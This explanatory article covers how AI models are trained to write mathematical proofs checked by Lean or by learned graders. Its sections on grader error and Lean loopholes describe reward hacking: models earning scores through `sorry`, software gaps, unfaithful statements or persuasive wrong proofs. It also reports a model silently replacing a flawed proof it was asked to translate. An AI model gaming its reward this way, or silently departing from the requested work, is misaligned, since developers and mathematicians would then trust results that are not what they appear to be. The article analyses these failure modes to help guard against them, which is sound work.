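# Training AI systems to produce reliably correct mathematical proofs

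## What a proof is, how a computer checks one, and how a model learns from the check

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement in steps, each of which follows from a definition, a result already proved, or earlier steps. Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose mixed with formulas, called written proofs, for other mathematicians to read. A formal proof is an argument in code, with every step spelled out, so that a program can check it. People write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants, and the one that AI developers use most is Lean.

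AI systems now produce proofs of both kinds, some of them far too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that, with the company's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he presented it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. With a proof that long, readers have to trust the program that checked it.

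Training the models also relies on checking programs. Developers have a model attempt many proofs, then score the attempts automatically and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. The model gets better at earning high scores, but whether it also gets better at mathematics depends on how closely the scores track correctness.

### Right answers and slow referees

A final answer is the easiest part of a solution to score, but it is weak evidence that the argument leading to it is valid. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. The method is invalid, because striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, although 12/24 equals 1/2. A program that compares only final answers would give the first calculation full marks. In research mathematics there is often no answer to compare, because the problem already states the result and the task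 is to prove it.

Checking examples cannot prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even, because there are infinitely many pairs. A proof covers all of them at once: if *m* = 2*r* and *n* = 2*s*, where *r* and *s* are whole numbers, then *m* + *n* = 2(*r* + *s*), which is also even. But one wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything that depends on it. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on October 6, and that three were taken down the next day because a sign error in one (a plus or minus the wrong way round) invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used.

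Finding errors of this sort in a written proof takes an expert who reads it line by line. Nobody can do that for every result they rely on, so mathematicians tend to trust papers by people they know and papers in journals they respect, a habit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes as a "trust bottleneck". AI makes this bottleneck worse. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of off-the-shelf coding agents work on topics in optimization and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which is encouraging, but they stressed that they had not checked all of it.

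Referees had trouble checking proofs that relied partly on computation well before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them. Georges Gonthier later rebuilt the proof in a proof assistant, Coq. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years before quitting from exhaustion, and that full publication took nearly eight years. Out of frustration, he started a project to bypass referees with a formal proof. A large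 collaboration finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. A laptop can re-check the main part in about five hours, but one set of inequalities needs about 5,000 hours of processor time.

Formal proof long remained a specialist pursuit because becoming certain of one theorem could take twenty work-years. The effort required has since fallen sharply. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had put a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, which The Indian Express also reported.

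### A small proof in Lean

Here is a complete formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, adapted from an example in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook on the Lean project's website.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨r, hr⟩, ⟨s, hs⟩ => ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]⟩
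```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as even if there exists (∃) a *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The next two lines state the theorem. Given natural numbers *m* and *n*, a proof `hm` that *m* is even and a proof `hn` that *n* is even, the sum *m* + *n* is even. The last two lines are the proof. The word `match` unpacks the assumptions, so that `hm` yields a number *r* and a proof `hr` that *m* = 2*r*, and `hn` yields *s* and `hs` in the same way. To show that *m* + *n* is even, the proof has to supply a number and show that *m* + *n* is twice that number. It supplies *r* + *s*. The part that begins with `rw`, short for "rewrite", then shows that *m* + *n* = 2(*r* + *s*). It replaces *m* by 2*r* and *n* by 2*s*, then uses the library fact `Nat.mul_add` to expand 2(*r* + *s*) into 2*r* + 2*s*. Both sides of the equation are now identical, which completes the proof.

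`rw` is a tactic, a command that performs one or more proof steps. Tactics can be elaborate, and their authors make mistakes, so Lean checks what they produce. Each tactic produces a long low-level expression, and a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks that expression against the statement. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is the same sort of operation as checking, in a programming language, that a function that takes a number is given one. In the example, the kernel confirms that *r* + *s* is a natural number, that the expression alongside it proves exactly *m* + *n* = 2(*r* + *s*), and that every library fact in it has the form in which the proof uses it. If the user types `r * s` instead of `r + s`, the rewriting fails with an error. A buggy tactic can therefore waste a user's time, but it cannot establish a false theorem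 unless the kernel also has a bug, which has happened.

If we replace everything from `by` to the closing square bracket with the word `sorry`, Lean still processes the file. `sorry` is Lean's keyword for a missing proof, and it lets people sketch a long argument and fill in the holes later. Lean warns that the declaration uses `sorry`, but other proofs can then cite the theorem as if it had been proved. Even 1 = 2 could be stated as a theorem this way. A training program that rewarded any file without errors would reward this too, so its builders have to rule out `sorry` explicitly.

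They also have to look further than the theorem in front of them. The reference manual on the Lean website warns that the editor's check marks appear even when the gap sits in some earlier theorem that the proof cites. The remedy is a command, `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem rests on, directly or through other theorems. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

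- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty.
- `Quot.sound`: when objects are grouped by a relation, related objects count as equal in the result.

A `sorry` anywhere in the chain adds the axiom `sorryAx` to the list. Any other unfamiliar name is an assumption that someone has added.

None of this checks whether the first line of the example defines "even" correctly. If it read `∃ k, n = k`, every number would count as even, and the theorem would be true, easy to prove and worthless, but the kernel would still accept the proof. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the written statement it translates. The kernel can't check this because it has no access to the written statement. A reader can check a six-line example at a glance, but the statement of a research theorem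 may rest on hundreds of definitions, which makes errors much harder to see.

Shared definitions reduce the risk, and most of them are in Mathlib, the common library that Lean's users have been building since 2017. Mathlib has its own definition of even (*n* = *r* + *r* for some *r*), and a beginner's guide by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, uses it to prove the theorem about sums by hand, much as above. The guide then uses a tactic called `exact?` to search the library, and it finds a one-line proof from a fact already there. Other tactics automate whole classes of routine argument. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* introduces one, `simp`, that repeatedly applies known identities wherever they fit. Mathlib gives a model in training worked examples to learn from, but it also limits what the model can prove. If the library lacks the definitions in some area of mathematics, somebody has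 to write them before the model can prove anything there.

Another layer of checking exists largely because of AI. Lean files can run arbitrary code when a computer builds them, and that code can interfere with the check or change how a statement reads. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator, whose release is dated to June 2026 by Lean FRO, the non-profit that maintains Lean. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it, and re-checks it outside that environment with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. It also confirms that the submission proves the trusted statement using only permitted axioms. People still have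 to judge whether the trusted file says the right thing.

### From a verdict to a better model

A language model produces text piece by piece, and its parameters determine how probable each next piece is. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters according to how the model's attempts score. The developer gives the model a statement, and the model writes a batch of attempted proofs. A checker scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the batch average more probable and those below it less probable, and moves on to the next statement.

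Suppose the checker accepts 2 attempts out of 32, so the average score is about 0.06. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, then makes each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.94, and each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.06. The method works without showing the model a correct proof. But if all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that statement. Much of the work in this field consists of finding statements that the model proves only some of the time.

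The loop is the same whatever does the scoring. Three kinds of score are in use:

| Score | What the checker examines | How an attempt can earn it without a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| Matching final answer | The answer, against a stored one | Bad steps or a guess happen to give the right answer |
| Acceptance by the kernel | A formal proof, against a formal statement | The statement is not faithful, or the attempt exploits a gap in the surrounding software |
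| Verdict of a learned grader | A written proof, read by a model trained to judge proofs | The grader misses an error, or confident wording sways it |

The three methods also differ in what they can check. Answer matching takes little compute but works only on problems with a short answer. The kernel needs both the statement and the proof written in code. A learned grader can take any written proof in any field, which makes it attractive, but it is the only one of the three whose judgment of the argument is an educated guess.

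A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in an exam, because training makes whatever passes more common. Even if the grader wrongly passes only one bad proof in a hundred, the model will produce more and more of them if they share a feature, such as a stock phrase for skipping a hard step. Earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. Kernel-based training is also exposed to it, through the software and the statements around the kernel.

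### The first language-model provers

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to verify software as well as mathematics. Mathlib followed in 2017, and the current version, Lean 4, was officially released in 2023. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, September 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-f, the first language-model prover to contribute to a formal library. GPT-f worked in Metamath, a minimal proof language, rather than Lean. Given a goal, it suggested possible next steps, a verifier discarded the invalid ones, and the search continued from the goals that looked most promising. Proofs it found went back into its training data. GPT-f proved 56.22% of about 1,000 theorems held out from training, against 21.16% for the best earlier system, and the Metamath community adopted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing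 ones. *FIMO* (2023), a paper on a set of formal test problems, reports that a successor by Polu and colleagues developed this retraining further under the name expert iteration.

GPT-f, an older system, gained little from being retrained twice on its own successful proofs. The larger model went from proving 42.56% of the validation theorems to 43.15%. When Polu and Sutskever also trained it to predict which goals its searches would prove, which let it learn from failures too, it reached 47.21%. Prior training on ordinary text, code and mathematics helped more than either, since a model of the same size without it reached only 31.58%. The verifier's signal therefore helped, but at that stage it refined abilities that came mostly from other training.

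GPT-f's results also depended on how many attempts it had at each theorem. The usual measure today is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of solving any problem, pass@*k* would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. GPT-f proved 42.90% of the validation theorems with 2 attempts each, so by this formula it should have proved more than 99.9% with 32, but it proved 56.50%. The formula overestimates because problems vary in difficulty; the model solves some on almost every attempt and others on hardly any, so more attempts help mainly with those in between.

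The size of an attempt also varies. One GPT-f attempt was an entire search, with up to 256 goals explored and 32 candidate steps for each, so 32 attempts could mean over 260,000 candidate steps for a single theorem. A pass@32 figure takes much less computation to produce when the system writes out one proof per attempt. A high pass@*k* is only useful if something can pick out the attempt that worked. The kernel can do this with little computation for formal proofs, but written proofs need a person or a learned grader.

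## What theory says about proof checkers, translation and imperfect graders

### Checking a proof and finding one

Each step of a formal proof either follows a rule of the logic or doesn't. One rule allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". To check a step that uses this rule, a program confirms that the two earlier lines are present and have the right form, regardless of what A and B mean. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, fits all the rules of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists") into one small figure with sixteen entries. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but checking them is the same kind of task. Checking can still be slow; one part of the Kepler proof took 5,000 hours.

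A program can also find a proof of any provable statement by writing out every possible text in order of length and checking each one. This is hopeless in practice, since 50 symbols give about 10^34 texts of length 20. A worse problem is that, even with unlimited computing power, the search runs forever if the statement has no proof, and we can never distinguish it from a search that is about to succeed.

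In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no program can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. The easiest way to see why is through the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved the same year that no program can always answer it. Suppose some program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. Run on its own code, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist. If a program stops, the record of its run is a proof that it stops, and if it never stops, a sound logic contains no such proof. A method for deciding provability would therefore solve the halting problem.

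*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that no language model, however good, can get around this. The result covers any program that proposes candidate proofs, with any budget of attempts, when a sound checker judges each one. If an attempt passes, the statement is provable. But there are always infinitely many provable statements for which every attempt in the budget fails. If there were only finitely many, we could list them in a table and consult it whenever the program failed. That would give us a perfect method for sorting provable statements from unprovable ones, which Church ruled out.

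This is less damaging than it sounds, because the infinitely many misses might all be statements nobody would care about, and a better model does find more proofs within the same budget. The more important point for training is that one accepted attempt settles a statement, while a thousand failures don't show that it is false or even hard. A developer who drops a statement after a thousand failures may be discarding one that is false because it was mistranslated, or a theorem the model was about to learn to prove.

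### What acceptance by the kernel establishes

If the kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid derivations, then any proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions used.

A single bug that makes a kernel unsound can let it accept a proof of any statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper about a large collaborative project in Lean, explains that such a bug can yield an accepted proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Any statement follows from `False`. Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in 2026.

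The standard defense is the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created Automath, an early proof-checking system. Under Barendregt and Wiedijk's definition, quoted in Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), the proof assistant must store the complete low-level proof, which may run to megabytes, so that a small program can check it against a small number of rules. People can then read that program closely, and anyone who still distrusts it can write another. Checking code can be short; the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only several hundred lines, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019).

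Lean meets the criterion by exporting its proofs in a format that other programs can read. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents an independent checker written in Lean itself, and another, nanoda, is written in Rust. A false proof now has to get past two programs written by different people. This helps a lot, but we can't multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, because both programmers may have misunderstood the same rule in the same way.

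A sound kernel would still be useless if the axioms contradicted each other. *Lean4Lean* cites a proof by Mario Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when we add some axioms asserting that very large sets exist. We still have to assume that this larger theory is consistent, since Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. This is probably the least worrying assumption on the list. As Kang and Kim point out, all proofs in a theory share it, and logicians have studied such questions for a century.

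Axioms need closer scrutiny when an author adds new ones. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) is unusually open about its additions. Its Lean proof contains no `sorry`, but it takes two results from the literature as axioms and runs 25 checking routines as compiled code outside the kernel. So the theorem holds if those two results are true, their formal versions are faithful, and Lean's compiler handled the 25 routines correctly. A second checker can't verify the compiled part because, as the Lean manual explains, external checkers have no access to the compiler. The Python programs that produced the proof's data, such as factorizations of large numbers, don't need to be trusted, because Lean checks the data itself. It can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, which is easy even when finding them was hard.

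### Proving a statement and translating a text

Whether the formal statement is faithful remains a question for people. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that even a faithful statement leaves more open than many readers suppose. Their subject is autoformalization, the translation of written mathematics into a formal language by a model, and they split it into two tasks:

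- Proving a given statement. Someone already has a faithful formal version of the theorem, and the model has to turn a written proof into a formal one. It succeeds when Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms.
- Translating a whole text. Every definition, lemma and argument in the Lean code has to mean the same as its counterpart in the original.

They warn that a model can prove the statement even if the written proof is wrong, and they illustrate this with a school exercise, which is to show that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is nonnegative whenever *x* ≥ −1. Their deliberately bad proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong (at *x* = 0 it gives −1, but *p*(0) = 1), and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* < 1. They asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. It returned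 a valid proof, which Lean accepted, but that proof used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square is never negative and *x* + 1 is nonnegative for *x* ≥ −1.

This happens because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't check the written proof. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful translation can't pass, so the model can succeed only by proving the theorem differently. In another of their tests, the model replaced even a valid proof about matrices with a shorter one. They also report mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

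A correct formal proof is weak evidence that the written proof is correct. It shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one way the written proof could fail, since any purported proof of a false theorem is wrong. The evidence is weaker still if the model silently repairs errors. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that a correct formal proof provides no information about the written one.

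### How hard is a faithful translation?

Their most striking claim is that resolving ambiguity when translating whole mathematical texts can be harder than the halting problem. They construct a textbook that contains a polynomial *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) with whole-number coefficients. The textbook defines *N* as the least *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and states that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The identity is trivial if *r* is a number, but that depends on whether such an *N* exists.

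For some polynomials, *N* and *r* don't exist. For example, if *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 is a solution for every *n*. In general, it is very hard to tell whether *N* exists. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Work on it showed that for any computer program there is a polynomial, with nine unknowns besides *n*, that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. *N* is then the smallest input on which the program runs forever.

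Suppose we had a magic device that solved the halting problem. We could use it to test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we would find *N* if it existed. But if the program stops on every input, we would test forever without learning that *N* doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method using the device works for every polynomial either. They construct even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty, by nesting more "for all" and "there exists" clauses in the definition of *N*.

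The mathematics behind this is standard, but it has limited bearing on ordinary papers. The theorem concerns a translator that must always answer correctly for every polynomial in an infinite family. It does not apply to a translator that may reply "I can't tell whether this number exists". An author who writes "the least *n* such that" has also normally just shown that such an *n* exists. A cautious translator could require a Lean proof of existence before using any such definition. It would sometimes reject good texts, but it would never let this particular error through. Proof search is also undecidable in general, yet models still find proofs.

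It is also debatable whether translation is the hard part. We can write the textbook's remark in Lean as "there is a least such *n*, and the identity holds for the corresponding *r*", which is arguably a faithful translation whether or not *N* exists. If *N* doesn't exist, the formal statement is false, and a sound kernel will not accept a proof of it. The statement is easy to write down, though deciding whether it is true may be harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues get their result because they require the translator to refuse whenever *N* doesn't exist, so the translator must also settle a hard mathematical question.

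This objection doesn't affect the practical part of their argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the least element of a nonempty set of natural numbers, and 0 for the empty set. A translation that defines *N* with `sInf` therefore makes *N* = 0 and *r* = 1 when no *N* exists. The identity becomes 4 = 4, and Lean accepts it. Conventions like this are useful to programmers, but they let a meaningless sentence pass as a theorem.

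Everyday ambiguity is also much more mundane than Hilbert's tenth problem. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six possible formal readings of a single integral sign, including the Riemann integral, the Lebesgue integral and an antiderivative. A competent reader usually picks the right one from context, but a model may not. How often models get it wrong has to be measured, because it can't be derived from worst-case theorems. One discouraging anecdote comes from Meta's 2026 attempt to translate 26 textbooks. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues examined that book and judged that none of the formalized statements was accurate.

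None of this undermines a theorem whose formal statement people have read and found faithful. If the statement means what it should and a sound kernel has accepted a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the accompanying paper contains errors. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. Checking the statement and every definition behind it is also far less work than checking the proof. In *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, the main theorem uses only four short definitions of its own.

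Vouching for the paper takes more than a Lean proof of its theorem, because other mathematicians will cite its lemmas and borrow its methods. If the Lean proof took a different route, it doesn't show whether those lemmas are true. An intermediate option is to state each of the paper's lemmas in Lean, have people check those statements, and prove them all. That would establish every result in the paper, though the written arguments between them might still contain mistakes.

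### A grader that is right 95% of the time

A learned grader avoids translation altogether, but on hard problems even a small error rate does a surprising amount of damage.

Take 10,000 attempts at a problem, of which 1% are correct. Suppose that the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 95 of the 100 correct proofs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Of the 590 proofs it accepts, only 95, or about 16%, are correct. In general, if a share *p* of attempts is correct and the grader accepts a share *s* of correct proofs and a share *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *s* fixed at 95%, this gives:

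| Share of attempts that are correct | Grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs | 1% of wrong proofs | 0.1% of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

A grader that looks excellent on a test set where half the proofs are correct can be nearly useless on a problem where one in a thousand is. As a rule of thumb, the fraction of wrong proofs the grader accepts must be much smaller than the fraction of the model's proofs that are correct. Correct attempts are rarest on research problems, so these problems need the best graders.

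Requiring the grader to accept a proof in two separate runs would raise the 16% to 78% if the two verdicts were independent. They rarely are, because a model that misses a subtle gap once is likely to miss it again.

Compare this with a sound checker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, independently of the others, then 100 attempts produce at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The checker finds it and rejects everything else, so we can rely on whatever comes out. With the 95% grader, the chance that a correct proof is among those accepted is almost as good, at 61%. But the grader will also accept about five wrong proofs, and somebody has to read the whole pile to find out which is which. (If the 1% is only an average over problems of varying difficulty, extra attempts help much less, as GPT-f's results showed.)

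### Why pressure on the grader makes it worse

The grader's error rate, treated so far as fixed, depends on which wrong proofs the grader has to judge. Both selection and training change which wrong proofs those are.

Suppose that the 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct proofs, 100 wrong but persuasive ones that the grader always accepts, and 9,800 ordinary wrong ones, of which it accepts 4%. Overall, the grader still accepts about 5% of wrong proofs. Suppose it also scores proofs, and the persuasive ones score slightly higher than the correct ones, perhaps because they skip the messy details. If we draw 10 attempts and keep the one with the highest score, it is correct about 9% of the time. With 100 attempts this rises to 23%, but with 300 it falls to 5%, because a batch that large nearly always contains a persuasive wrong proof, which scores higher than any correct one. With a sound checker,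 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of a correct proof.

Training has a similar effect. In a simple version, each round trains the model to produce exactly the mix of attempts that the grader accepted in the round before:

| Rounds of training | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Other wrong | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 67% | 35% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% | 0.3% | 97% |
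| 10 | 37% | 63% | about 0% | 98% |
| 50 | 7% | 93% | about 0% | over 99% |

At first the training works very well. The ordinary wrong proofs disappear, and the share of correct ones rises from 1% to 46%. The remaining proofs are either correct, which the grader accepts 95% of the time, or wrong but persuasive, which it always accepts. Further training compounds this small difference, so the share of correct proofs falls while the score keeps rising. By the end the grader accepts practically every wrong proof, although the grader itself has not changed.

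These numbers are invented, and real training is less extreme. Developers can stop early, retrain the grader on the wrong proofs it scored highly, or have experts check a sample. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate real graders are. But the direction of the effect is the same whenever the model can produce some kind of wrong proof that the grader scores above a correct one.

If we replace the grader with a sound kernel, persuasive but wrong proofs earn no reward, and the model stops producing them. The remaining loopholes, in the surrounding software and in formal statements that don't match the original problem, matter most where the model can't find a legitimate proof. If a statement is false, only an exploit can earn a reward, so training will make an exploit more common even if it first turns up once in a million attempts.

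## Training experiments with Lean as the judge

Training with Lean as the judge requires a language model, a large set of formal statements, and a program that runs Lean on the model's output. Experiments from the past few years differ mainly in how they use Lean's verdicts.

### Keeping the proofs that check

The simplest method is expert iteration, in which developers discard every proof that fails and retrain the model on the rest. GPT-f's developers used an early form of it. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes the version used by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The current model attempts the statements it has not yet proved, Lean checks the attempts, and DeepSeek adds the accepted proofs to the training data. The company then trains a better model on the enlarged dataset and repeats the process on the statements still unproved.

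Lean is only a filter here. The model learns to imitate accepted proofs and makes no use of rejected ones. Each round may also add less than the one before. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a related task, shortening formal proofs that already check. Its model wrote four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model trained on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. The test proofs were for problems from miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly high-school competition problems in Lean, half of them for testing. Before this training, one attempt shortened a proof by 18% on average. After one, two and three rounds, the figure was 33%, 45% and 49%.

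### Comparing attempts with one another

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. Most recent provers train with some version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. It compares a group of attempts at the same statement, as in the method described earlier, but also divides by the standard deviation. An attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ (1 if Lean accepts it, 0 if not) has the advantage

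*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / std

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts check. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 checks, its advantage is +2.65, so the division gives rare successes more weight.

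Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*)

where "clip" replaces ρ by the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a successful attempt earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable, and a failed one earns none once it has become 20% less probable. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much. In practice the program computes ρ separately for each token, the short piece of text that the model produces at each step.

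If all 8 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is common on hard problems. For a model with a 1% chance of proving a statement, all attempts fail in 92% of groups of 8, and still in 72% of groups of 32. Developers therefore choose statements to suit the model. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that were difficult but within their model's reach, and generated 32 proofs for each of 256 problems per round. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, first gave their models eight attempts at each statement and kept those with one to four successes. That left about 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for another.

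### What reinforcement learning adds

Testing the same model before and after this stage shows what the stage contributes. Kim and Yun (2026) reran both versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a prover from 2024, in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. With 32 attempts per problem, its score on the miniF2F test rose from 46.2% to 48.0%. The smallest model in the Kimina-Prover family gained 2.45 points and reached 71.3%, according to Project Numina and Kimi's *Kimina-Prover-RL-0.6B*. The model host Featherless AI lists a gain of 3.68 points for another model trained with the same software. The test has 244 problems, so these gains amount to between four and nine more problems solved.

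Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, called the record of reinforcement learning in formal proving "rather ordinary so far" and tried to improve on it. Their prover beat DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 by 6.6 points, but they had also trained it on many more proofs and on examples of self-correction, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Lean's reward.

These small gains usually understate the total value of Lean's verdict, because the model has already trained on a huge number of proofs that Lean accepted before reinforcement learning begins. Much of the benefit is therefore already in the "before" score. A better test would train one copy of a model on checked proofs and another on unchecked ones, which none of these comparisons does.

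Reinforcement learning also seems to improve a model's reliability on theorems it can already prove more than it expands the range of theorems it can prove. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They started from general Qwen3 models, trained them on accepted proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and then on further rounds of accepted proofs and corrections, and finished with reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning went on, the models proved more theorems on a single attempt. But the share they proved at least once in 32 attempts leveled off, and could fall late in training, because the attempts had become too similar. Lin and colleagues restored some variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the earlier model it came from.

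Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the two training methods directly. After two rounds of expert iteration, they gave one copy of their proof-shortening model a third round and trained another copy with reinforcement learning:

| Average shortening | Third round of expert iteration | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, one attempt | 49.0% | 63.6% |
| miniF2F, best of 32 | 72.3% | 70.9% |
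| PutnamBench, one attempt | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| PutnamBench, best of 32 | 26.3% | 21.1% |

(PutnamBench is a set of about 650 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition in North America.) Shortening a proof isn't the same as finding one, but the similar result from Goedel-Prover-V2 makes a general pattern more likely. The pattern also fits GRPO's formula, which reinforces whatever succeeded in the group and provides no signal on a problem where nothing did. So a developer who can make only one attempt per theorem should probably prefer reinforcement learning, while one who can make thousands has less to gain from it.

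### One tactic at a time or the whole proof at once

Many later provers searched for proofs step by step, as GPT-f did, with Lean checking each tactic the model proposed. This kind of search never builds on a step Lean has rejected, but it calls Lean constantly, and the model has no overall plan for the proof.

The alternative is to have the model write the whole proof and run Lean once at the end. An early error may then spoil everything after it, but the model can first reason about the problem in prose. By the spring of 2025, this approach had overtaken step-by-step search on miniF2F. In a comparison by Ren and colleagues, BFS-Prover, a search-based prover with 7 billion parameters, reached 70.8% with a budget of about 2.5 million candidate steps per problem. A version of Kimina-Prover of the same size also reached 70.8%, with 1,024 whole proofs per problem, and the 7-billion-parameter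 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 75.6% with 32. The whole-proof models made far fewer attempts, but the budgets are hard to compare because a whole proof is much longer than a tactic (about 4,500 tokens on average for this DeepSeek model, including its reasoning). The models were also trained differently.

Reasoning in prose explains part of this. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's largest model, with 671 billion parameters, can either write Lean code straight away or reason first. With 32 attempts per problem, it proved 73.8% of miniF2F without reasoning and 82.4% with reasoning, which took about nine times as much text. The extra text alone doesn't account for the gain, because 1,024 attempts without reasoning proved only 76.7%, despite producing far more text in total than 32 attempts with reasoning.

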